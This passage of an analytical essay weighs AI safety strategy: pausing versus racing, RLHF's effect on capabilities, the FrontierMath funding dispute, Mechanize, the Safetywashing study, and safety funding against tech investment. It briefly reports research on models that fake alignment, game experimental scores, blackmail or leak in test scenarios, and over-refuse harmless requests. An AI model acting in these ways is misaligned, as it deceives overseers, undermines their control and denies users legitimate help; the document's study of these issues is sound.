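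The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens during it. Chips would continue to accumulate, so progress could be faster when it resumed. In Gan's model, a delay is worthwhile only because safety researchers learn something during it. If they learn nothing, extra time with dangerous systems just adds to the risk. If safety research does need the best models, researchers will learn less during a pause. If they can still learn a lot from existing models, a pause is more useful and the case for building stronger ones is weaker.

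### The case against delay

Others think that slowing AI down would let people die whom AI could have saved. The investor Marc Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder" in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Amodei, who trained as a biologist, went into AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research.

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did so much to spread the fear of superintelligence, gave this view its most careful defence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die of something. Suppose a person can expect 40 more years of life, but would get 400 if a safe superintelligence cured ageing. Even with a 90% chance of immediate death, the gamble offers the same number of years on average:

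0.1 × 400 = 40

Even if the gamble is worth taking, waiting might improve the odds. Bostrom concludes that in many cases the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

About 60 million people die each year, which is 0.75% of the eight billion people alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than it lost only if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be about 0.075 points.

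Whether a delay is justified therefore depends largely on how great one believes the danger is. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, so even a delay that removed all of that risk would fail the stricter test. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should accept a year's delay if it removes at least 15% of that risk. In Gan's main case, 12 extra months under a common rule lower the risk by 28 percentage points, far more than either test requires.

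Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. Counting future generations makes the case for delay much stronger, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while waiting a year would do them very little harm. A patient can refuse surgery, but a company that builds superintelligence takes the gamble for everyone, and Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to do that.

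### Should worried people work at AI companies?

Carlsmith's essay shows how far someone can agree with Anthropic's critics and still take a job there. He thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In a wiser world, he writes, nobody would let any of these companies try. But his job is to help write the principles that describe how Claude should behave, and he thinks this work could do good even if Anthropic as a whole did harm.

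He took several objections seriously:

| Objection | Carlsmith's reply |
|---|---|
| People can work for a halt better from outside | The world also needs technical safety work, and companies can publish evidence of danger |
| Anthropic already employs too many safety researchers | This is a real cost, but his particular job is better done there |
| Employees can't speak freely | He needs approval only for writing about his work at Anthropic |
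| Colleagues and money will change his views | He will keep talking to people who disagree, and make sure he can afford to leave |
| Joining looks like an endorsement | He published his disagreements with the company |

The reply about bias is probably the weakest of these. As readers pointed out in the comments, a person whose views have shifted under pressure from colleagues will usually feel that he has learned something. Carlsmith's public record at least lets other people notice if his views change.

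80,000 Hours has become more selective about the jobs it lists at leading AI companies, which used to include some with only a loose connection to safety. Its guide to working at these companies later said that such a job could be the best choice for some readers and very harmful for others to take. In 2024, after news reports damaged 80,000 Hours' trust in OpenAI, some members of the movement urged it to stop advertising the company's jobs altogether. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that the only OpenAI roles it now listed were in security and direct safety work, and that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky argued that many people could do the most good at a company like Anthropic, though he didn't think everyone interested in safety should work there.

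The distinction between safety jobs and other jobs is sensible, but a safety researcher can also help a company compete by making its products more reliable and improving its reputation. Whether the safety benefits outweigh that effect depends on the same unknown numbers as the company's own decision to enter the race.

### The proposal for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a way for companies to slow down without falling behind one another. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

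A week later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on a limit and have to put safeguards in place before each step beyond it. Altman and Brockman want to keep building smarter AI, so their plan would control the pace of development without ending it.

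If a limit on speed bound every company, none could use the usual excuse that it can't slow down alone. But Gan's model implies that a voluntary limit wouldn't last, because each company would gain by breaking it while the others obeyed. The model also predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

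Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei had said companies would need a US government waiver to coordinate their pace. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI that month, using the companies' public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement to slow down.

Perplexity may also be too narrow a measure. A company that had reached the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model better at carrying out tasks without making it any better at predicting text. The model would then be more capable of acting on its own, but its perplexity would be no lower. A limit would work better if it also covered what models can do, and if someone outside the companies ran the tests.

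## Safety research that also advanced capabilities

People who worry about AI can help to build AGI through safety research, without founding an AI company or buying shares in one. A technique that makes a model do what its users want may make it safer, but also makes it easier to sell. The public can use a hard test to see how fast AI is improving, and developers can use it to see which of their experiments are working.

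### Training a model on people's preferences

In reinforcement learning, programmers usually wrote the rule for the reward themselves, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected this problem with the fear that powerful AI might pursue the wrong goals. The six researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg. They replaced the formula with people's judgments:

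1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. The system trains to get the highest score it can from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies more clips to compare.

The reward model gives each clip a score, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that a person will prefer the first:

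chance of preferring A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88%. The researchers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

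OpenAI later applied the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of a web page rather than to be helpful. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more ideas for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story. About 40 contractors wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked its responses to other requests. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

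Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment at the time than training larger models.

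InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. But it mostly did what users asked even when this could cause harm, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to. OpenAI had made the model better at serving its users, which protects other people only if the users mean well.

### Did human feedback speed up the race?

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) appeared two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In it, Christiano defended his part in developing the method. He had always expected RLHF to fail on tasks too hard for people to judge, and wanted to move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge. Few researchers would work on those methods while they thought learning from human judgments was impractical, so he first had to show that the simple version worked.

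Christiano thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because companies could get nearly the same results by having models imitate good answers, and would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He also argued that keeping AI awkward to use would only hide its progress, leading to a more sudden change later. He compared that approach to opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn people against taxation.

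Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied under the post that human feedback was nearly the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He said Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI, was the only other company that had set up RLHF training. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had caught on because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models already were.

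The 2022 results give Habryka some support. About 73% of the time, raters preferred InstructGPT to a version that had only imitated the contractors' answers, so the reinforcement learning improved the product. But the results can't show how many people would have used a slightly worse chatbot on the same free website.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its cause. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to 16. In a later footnote, Christiano estimated that all his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had saved AI developers perhaps a few days. Both men are well informed, but these are guesses, and Christiano was assessing the effects of his own work.

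Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway also weakens the case for having done it. If they would have done so soon, he sped up AI very little, but he also gave safety researchers only a short head start. He conceded that this head start was worth less than he had hoped, because the more advanced methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so he could have waited. He also thought critics had a better argument against safety-minded people helping to train language models at all. That criticism applies to OpenAI's early safety staff in general and, indirectly, to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant.

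### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Epoch AI, a research institute founded in 2022, measures and forecasts progress in AI. Open Philanthropy helped fund it, and many effective altruists regarded it as part of the effort to make AI safe. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. The best models solved about 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%, a result it featured in its marketing, as The Decoder reported.

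On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. An Epoch contractor then revealed in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's support. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most people assumed that no AI company could see them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms:

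- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- It can see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch holds back for independent tests.
- Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.
- Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before o3.

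Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. The contract only partly excused Epoch, which acknowledged that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and had told some of them.

Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it because the 50 held-back problems weren't ready yet.

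Even if OpenAI kept its word, it could use the problems to improve its models. Researchers who hold a benchmark can run it on dozens of small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Other companies would learn only how their finished models did. Some critics thought this kind of testing mattered more than extra training data, because hard and reliable tests are scarce. One commenter accepted that the benchmark might speed up AI but still thought it worthwhile, because the public could use it to see how capable AI was becoming.

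The speed-up was probably small. Another commenter estimated that the whole benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily have spent on hiring mathematicians itself. The secrecy did more obvious damage, because mathematicians who thought they were helping to warn the world about AI had no chance to refuse to help OpenAI. Epoch promised to tell future contributors who was paying and who would see their work before they agreed to take part.

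### Mechanize

Three months later Besiroglu left Epoch with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to start a company called Mechanize. They announced that it would produce what developers needed for "the full automation of the economy". Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) reports that they began with software engineering, worked with leading AI laboratories and had backers including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

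Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which an AI agent must use a computer, finish long tasks, deal with interruptions and work with others. A program or a person scores the result, and the developer uses the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. This resembles the founders' earlier work on benchmarks at Epoch. A benchmark also consists of tasks and a way to score them, so a developer can turn it into a training environment by training a model to raise the score.

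The founders' intended market was the world's wages, which Besiroglu put at more than $60 trillion a year, including $18 trillion in the United States, according to Arab Times. Kevin Roose of the New York Times doubted that the method would work as well for jobs where success is hard to measure, according to *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*.

*The future of AI is already written*, by Mechanize's founders (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), argues that somebody will inevitably build agents that replace workers entirely, because these will be so much more useful than tools that assist workers. It concludes that people can only choose "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Anthropic's defenders make a similar prediction, but they want to make AGI safer, whereas Mechanize's founders want full automation sooner.

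Inevitability alone doesn't justify hurrying automation, because hurrying leaves less time to prepare. The founders think the benefits outweigh the lost time, because they expect automation to make people far richer and consider the usual fears about AI exaggerated. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the company, wrote in *You Better Mechanize* that people with their beliefs could hardly have decided otherwise.

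Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, praised the founders' work at Epoch but said he was "sad to see this". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) also reports criticism from Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, and new doubts about Epoch's integrity. Epoch publicly wished its former staff luck. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had helped start Epoch to learn more about AI and its risks, and had become less worried as he learned.

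Some effective altruists asked whether Epoch should return unspent money to donors who had given it because they were worried about AI. But nobody in that discussion identified a promise Epoch had broken, and Epoch won a new grant in 2026. One of Mechanize's investors argued that AI that does ordinary jobs is much less worrying than the superhuman researchers Amodei and Altman hope to build. Others replied that a company can't automate the whole economy without also automating AI research.

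Mechanize is weaker evidence against safety research than RLHF, because Mechanize's founders openly disagreed with the safety movement. But it does show that a funder who pays people to study AI progress can't control what they conclude or where they later use their skills.

### Why safety work often improves the product

Safety researchers and customers want many of the same things from a model, such as the ability to understand instructions, admit what it doesn't know, and resist hijacking through malicious web pages. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to adopt safety methods that help with these, and doing so usually makes the model more valuable.

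Safety methods that make a model worse at its work are harder to sell. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss of performance an "alignment tax" and warn that developers may not adopt a method if the tax is high. Their own training at first made the model worse at some standard tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing in more of GPT-3's original training. Safety methods that also help to sell AI will therefore tend to spread most widely.

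A funder could avoid this problem by supporting only work with no commercial use, such as removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons. But that would exclude much of the work most likely to affect how companies build AI. A funder could instead ask whether a project does more for safety than training a better model would.

### The safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), working mainly at the Center for AI Safety, tried to answer this with data in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that companies could present ordinary progress as safety progress by reporting tests on which any better model would do well. They used 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each of 26 chat models a single capability score, then checked whether models that ranked higher on this score also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means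 they are unrelated, and −100% means one reverses the other.

| Safety test | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people are likely to prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33% |
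| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another, so the first four safety tests measured much the same thing as the capability tests. About half of the safety tests the researchers examined tracked capability closely. Small differences in a test's formula could decide the result. One measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right had a correlation of 96% with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers, while another measure without that reward had a correlation of only 20%.

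Ren and colleagues blamed safetywashing on companies' public relations, on a habit of labelling anything a safety team produces as safety research, and on researchers who describe capability work as safety to win grants. They advised researchers to report how closely any new safety test tracks capability, and to concentrate on problems that better models alone won't solve.

This is useful advice for a philanthropist, because companies will pay for better models anyway. But a test can be useful despite a high correlation. People are better off with a truthful model even if it became truthful by getting cleverer. The study also doesn't show whether a particular method works. Researchers can test that by applying the method to one model and comparing the model before and after, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The weapons result is partly due to the test's design, which counts more knowledge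 as more danger.

Newer studies support the warning about single scores. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On a test of spotting unsafe behaviour by AI agents, overall accuracy had a 71% correlation with scores on a standard knowledge test, but the ability to recognise harmless behaviour had a correlation of only 16%. By the test's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. More capable models also tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44%.

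Small samples can mislead, though. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −64% between two safety tests across seven models, but the correlation disappeared with 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, so their exact percentages deserve some caution too.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used eight safety tests and far more models, 192 in all. They didn't compare the results with capability, but they found that explaining them took three separate abilities rather than a single "safety" ability: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling requests that are harmful only in context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise its model's scores on some safety tests just by making the model less helpful.

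## Safety grants compared with investment in AI

Philanthropists can pay for safety research that companies have little commercial reason to fund, and they now have far more money for it. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Technology companies are spending hundreds of times as much on data centres and chips.

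### Why Coefficient Giving is spending faster

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives two main reasons for the expansion. Many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so research that starts late may be useless. Coefficient Giving also expects other donors to bring much more money soon, and it wants organisations to start growing before then because they need time to hire and plan.

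It has therefore urged its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries. It has also reduced its own review, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, with approval 12 days after the first conversation. Fast decisions make sense if time is short, but fewer people now have a chance to stop a bad grant.

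Three of the largest recent grants went to research organisations:

| Recipient | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Mathematical theory and rigorous experiments on alignment |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Research on models that only pretend to be aligned, and on preventing a misaligned model from doing damage |
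| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Tests and data on AI progress, and new work on the economics of AI |

Resolution is a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its $160 million grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that the best AI models can now help with theoretical research. The founders want to use these models to find stronger reasons for trusting that a system is aligned, or evidence that alignment is very hard. They prefer theory partly because researchers can check a proof, whereas an AI system told to raise an experimental score may find a way to do so without making anything safer. The money will pay for researchers and computing power, but not for training large models.

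The yearly totals probably leave out grants for AI policy, because Coefficient Giving describes them as technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and mentions its policy work separately. It also counts biosecurity separately, and has committed over $150 million to it so far in 2026.

### Other funders and the companies' own research

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and may direct several hundred million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn makes many of his donations, gave about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20–40 million in 2026.

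Governments have spent less on this kind of research. The British government launched a fund, the Alignment Project, with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund later grew to £30 million, according to Resolution, whose founders include members of the team that ran it. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, according to its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

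Adding up every announcement would count some money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to one research nonprofit from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, whose totals already include that money. A generous guess for safety funding from all donors and governments in 2026 might be $2 billion.

AI companies may well spend more than that on safety, but they don't publish comparable figures. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that in 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither figure is a record of what a company spent. Gan's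 model assumes that a laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. At that rate, a company that spent $50 billion a year on computing would put $2.5 billion into safety, more than the guess above for all donors and governments combined. Even with full access to a company's accounts, people would disagree about how much it spent on safety, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

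### Hundreds of dollars for every safety dollar

Five technology companies plan to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Capital investments pay for lasting assets such as buildings and computers. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, may spend $88 billion.

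For the four companies other than SpaceX, this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that the four spent over $210 billion from July to September 2026, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. This implies that they spent about $250 billion in 2024.

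Private investors have also put money directly into AI developers. Anthropic alone raised $95 billion in two private rounds in 2026, before its stock market listing. Adding this to the capital spending would count some of the money twice, because Anthropic pays companies such as Amazon and Google for computing power, and they use such income to build more data centres.

| Investment | Coefficient Giving's safety commitments that year | Dollars invested per safety dollar |
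|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, 2024: about $250 billion | $168 million | About 1,500 |
| The same four companies, 2026: $720–740 billion | About $1 billion | 720–740 |
| Five companies, including SpaceX, 2026: up to $828 billion | About $1 billion | Up to 828 |
| Anthropic's two private rounds, 2026: $95 billion | About $1 billion | 95 |

Safety commitments have grown faster than capital spending since 2024, so the ratio of capital spending to safety commitments for the four companies has halved, but the gap in dollars has nearly tripled. The five companies plan to spend $1 billion about every 11 hours.

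These comparisons are unfair in several ways. The grant figures are commitments rather than spending. Epoch will use its $68 million over three years, and Resolution gets $52 million of its grant only if it hires well and needs the computing power. Much of the capital spending isn't aimed at AGI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent from July to September. Cloud companies are also building for customers they already have. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's latest results. But the same data centres can train frontier models, so their owners may help to bring AGI closer without aiming to.

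A fairer comparison would be between spending on all safety research and spending on all research that makes models more capable. If a quarter of the $828 billion pays for capabilities work, and donors, governments and companies together spend $10 billion on safety, the ratio is about 21 to 1. Both assumptions are invented, but they show that the real imbalance could be much smaller than 828 to 1 and still be large.

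### Jones's model of how much to spend

A ratio can't show how much safety research is enough, since a good idea may cost far less than a data centre. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones approaches the question through the value of the lives at risk. He starts from the $10 million that American government agencies typically use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

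In the model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then, people can give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

*δ* = (1 − *φ*) × *δ*₀ + *φ* × *δ*₀ × e^(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that money could ever remove, *x* is spending, and *α* measures how well the spending works. The first dollars do the most good. People should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected life. Jones rearranges this condition as:

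*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income to spend, *η* is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If *η* is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

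In the main case, the risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones counts only people alive now. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
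| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the money hardly reduced it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones concluded that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, over $310 billion a year. He doesn't claim to know the exact number, but thinks it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

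His main result is hard to reconcile with the value of life he starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a gain worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to mix its units, counting ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. If both calculations used ten years, the first dollar spent in the main case would return about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend would be nothing. If the risk were 5%, the first dollar would return about $2, so a large programme could still be worthwhile.

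How well the money works has the least evidence behind it of any input. With about 340 million Americans, removing a 1% risk is worth $34 trillion to them, so a billion dollars is well spent if it removes at least 1/34,000 of the risk. In Jones's main case it removes only about 1/90,000, but that figure comes from an assumption about spending an entire year's GDP. The first few billion dollars would go to the best researchers and the most promising projects, and might easily do a hundred times better. They might also do nothing, or increase the risk by helping developers go faster.

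Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much higher government spending on catastrophic risks. They think longtermism goes too far as a guide for governments because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. The case for spending more than $1 billion therefore doesn't depend on Jones's percentages or on counting future generations. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. A 1% tax on the five companies' capital spending would raise about $8 billion, several times what donors are likely to give in 2026.

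### Are money or people now the limit?

AI safety is no longer as neglected as it was when Holden Karnofsky made the case for it in 2016. By effective altruists' formula, an extra dollar does a hundredth as much good once a field's annual funding has grown from $10 million to $1 billion, unless the problem has also become more important or easier to work on. AI safety probably has become easier to work on, because researchers can now study models that deceive people or break rules, instead of imagining them. Its funding has also caught up with that of older causes. According to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), Coefficient Giving has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, about what it expects to commit to AI safety.

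Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on what it can do. It has launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organisations, and hopes to attract people who now work at AI companies. But it expects to keep turning down many good proposals, so some people who could use more money aren't getting it.

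Money can increase the number of researchers, but at first it may mainly move them between organizations. Resolution aims to have 40–80 staff within two years. Its founding team came from the British institute and from Timaeus, another safety research group, so the field gains fewer researchers than Resolution employs. It offers much higher pay than universities and nonprofits usually do, though it can't match the shares that frontier developers give their employees. Higher pay may draw people back from those companies, or it may raise costs for smaller nonprofits that compete for the same researchers.

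If AI can do much of the research, the limit could change again, because a funder could buy more research without finding more researchers. Resolution plans to spend heavily on using models to look for proofs and run experiments. But companies could use the same models to improve capabilities, and they have far more computing power.

### Do warnings of extinction attract investors?

Some critics think that people who warn about extinction help attract the investment in AI that they are trying to outweigh. A technology that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful, so investors may conclude that its owners will become rich. A 2023 editorial in Nature made a version of this argument.

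In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the warnings had this effect and found none. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a better explanation, because it made investors keener and other people more worried. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has an interest in the answer. But the dates support their view. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the institute's open letter and four months before AI companies' leaders signed the statement on extinction. Nick Bostrom had published his warnings in 2014 without setting off a comparable boom.

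Unlike AI companies, tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. A company that says its product might kill everyone invites regulation, and in 2026 consumers used AI companies' own calls for a slowdown as evidence in a lawsuit against them. Many of the people who warn most loudly, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, want governments to stop the companies altogether.

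Some evidence supports the critics. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made readers think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, which is the first step in the critics' argument. Fear also led a few early investors, such as Musk and Tallinn, to put money into AI, but they supplied far too little to explain the later boom.

Anthropic's filing for that listing is a poor example of fear as advertising. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if they don't, so lawyers may have included its warnings as a precaution. The filing also covers more mundane risks, such as Anthropic being left with rented computing equipment that doesn't suit its needs. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it played down the danger from AI, which Anthropic would have had little reason to do if talk of catastrophe helped sell shares.

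In November, however, Anthropic told investors that AI was about to speed up its progress dramatically. People worried about losing control of AI could take this as a warning, while investors could take it as a forecast that Anthropic's products would soon improve much faster. The successful listing doesn't show which reading mattered, because Anthropic's fast-growing revenue was reason enough to buy the shares.

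## Charitable fortunes that depend on company shares

Anthropic's listing made its founders and many of its staff rich, and they have promised much of this wealth to charity. Effective altruists have relied on a fortune like this before. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was on course to become one of the largest funders of AI safety, but his company failed later that year, and some of the charities he had supported had to give money back.

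### FTX's Future Fund

Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to earn money and give it away. In February 2022 the charitable arm of FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund to support work on AI risk, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. Its head was Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Holden Karnofsky about existential risk in 2010. The fund hoped to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. That April, FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, almost four times as much.

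Between May and September, FTX paid $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which later published the one-sentence statement on extinction. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, received $1.25 million. A team there that tested AI models later became METR.

In November customers tried to withdraw their deposits, and FTX couldn't repay them because it had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

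Some grantees had made plans around money that never came. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for help, but it also paused most of its new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much less money the field now had. Grantees who had received their money could lose it, because American law lets a bankrupt company's administrators recover some of the payments it made before it failed. The administrators can often take back a gift made in the previous two years if the company was already insolvent, even if the recipient knew nothing of any fraud. A charity usually can't argue, as a supplier could, that it provided something of equal value in return.

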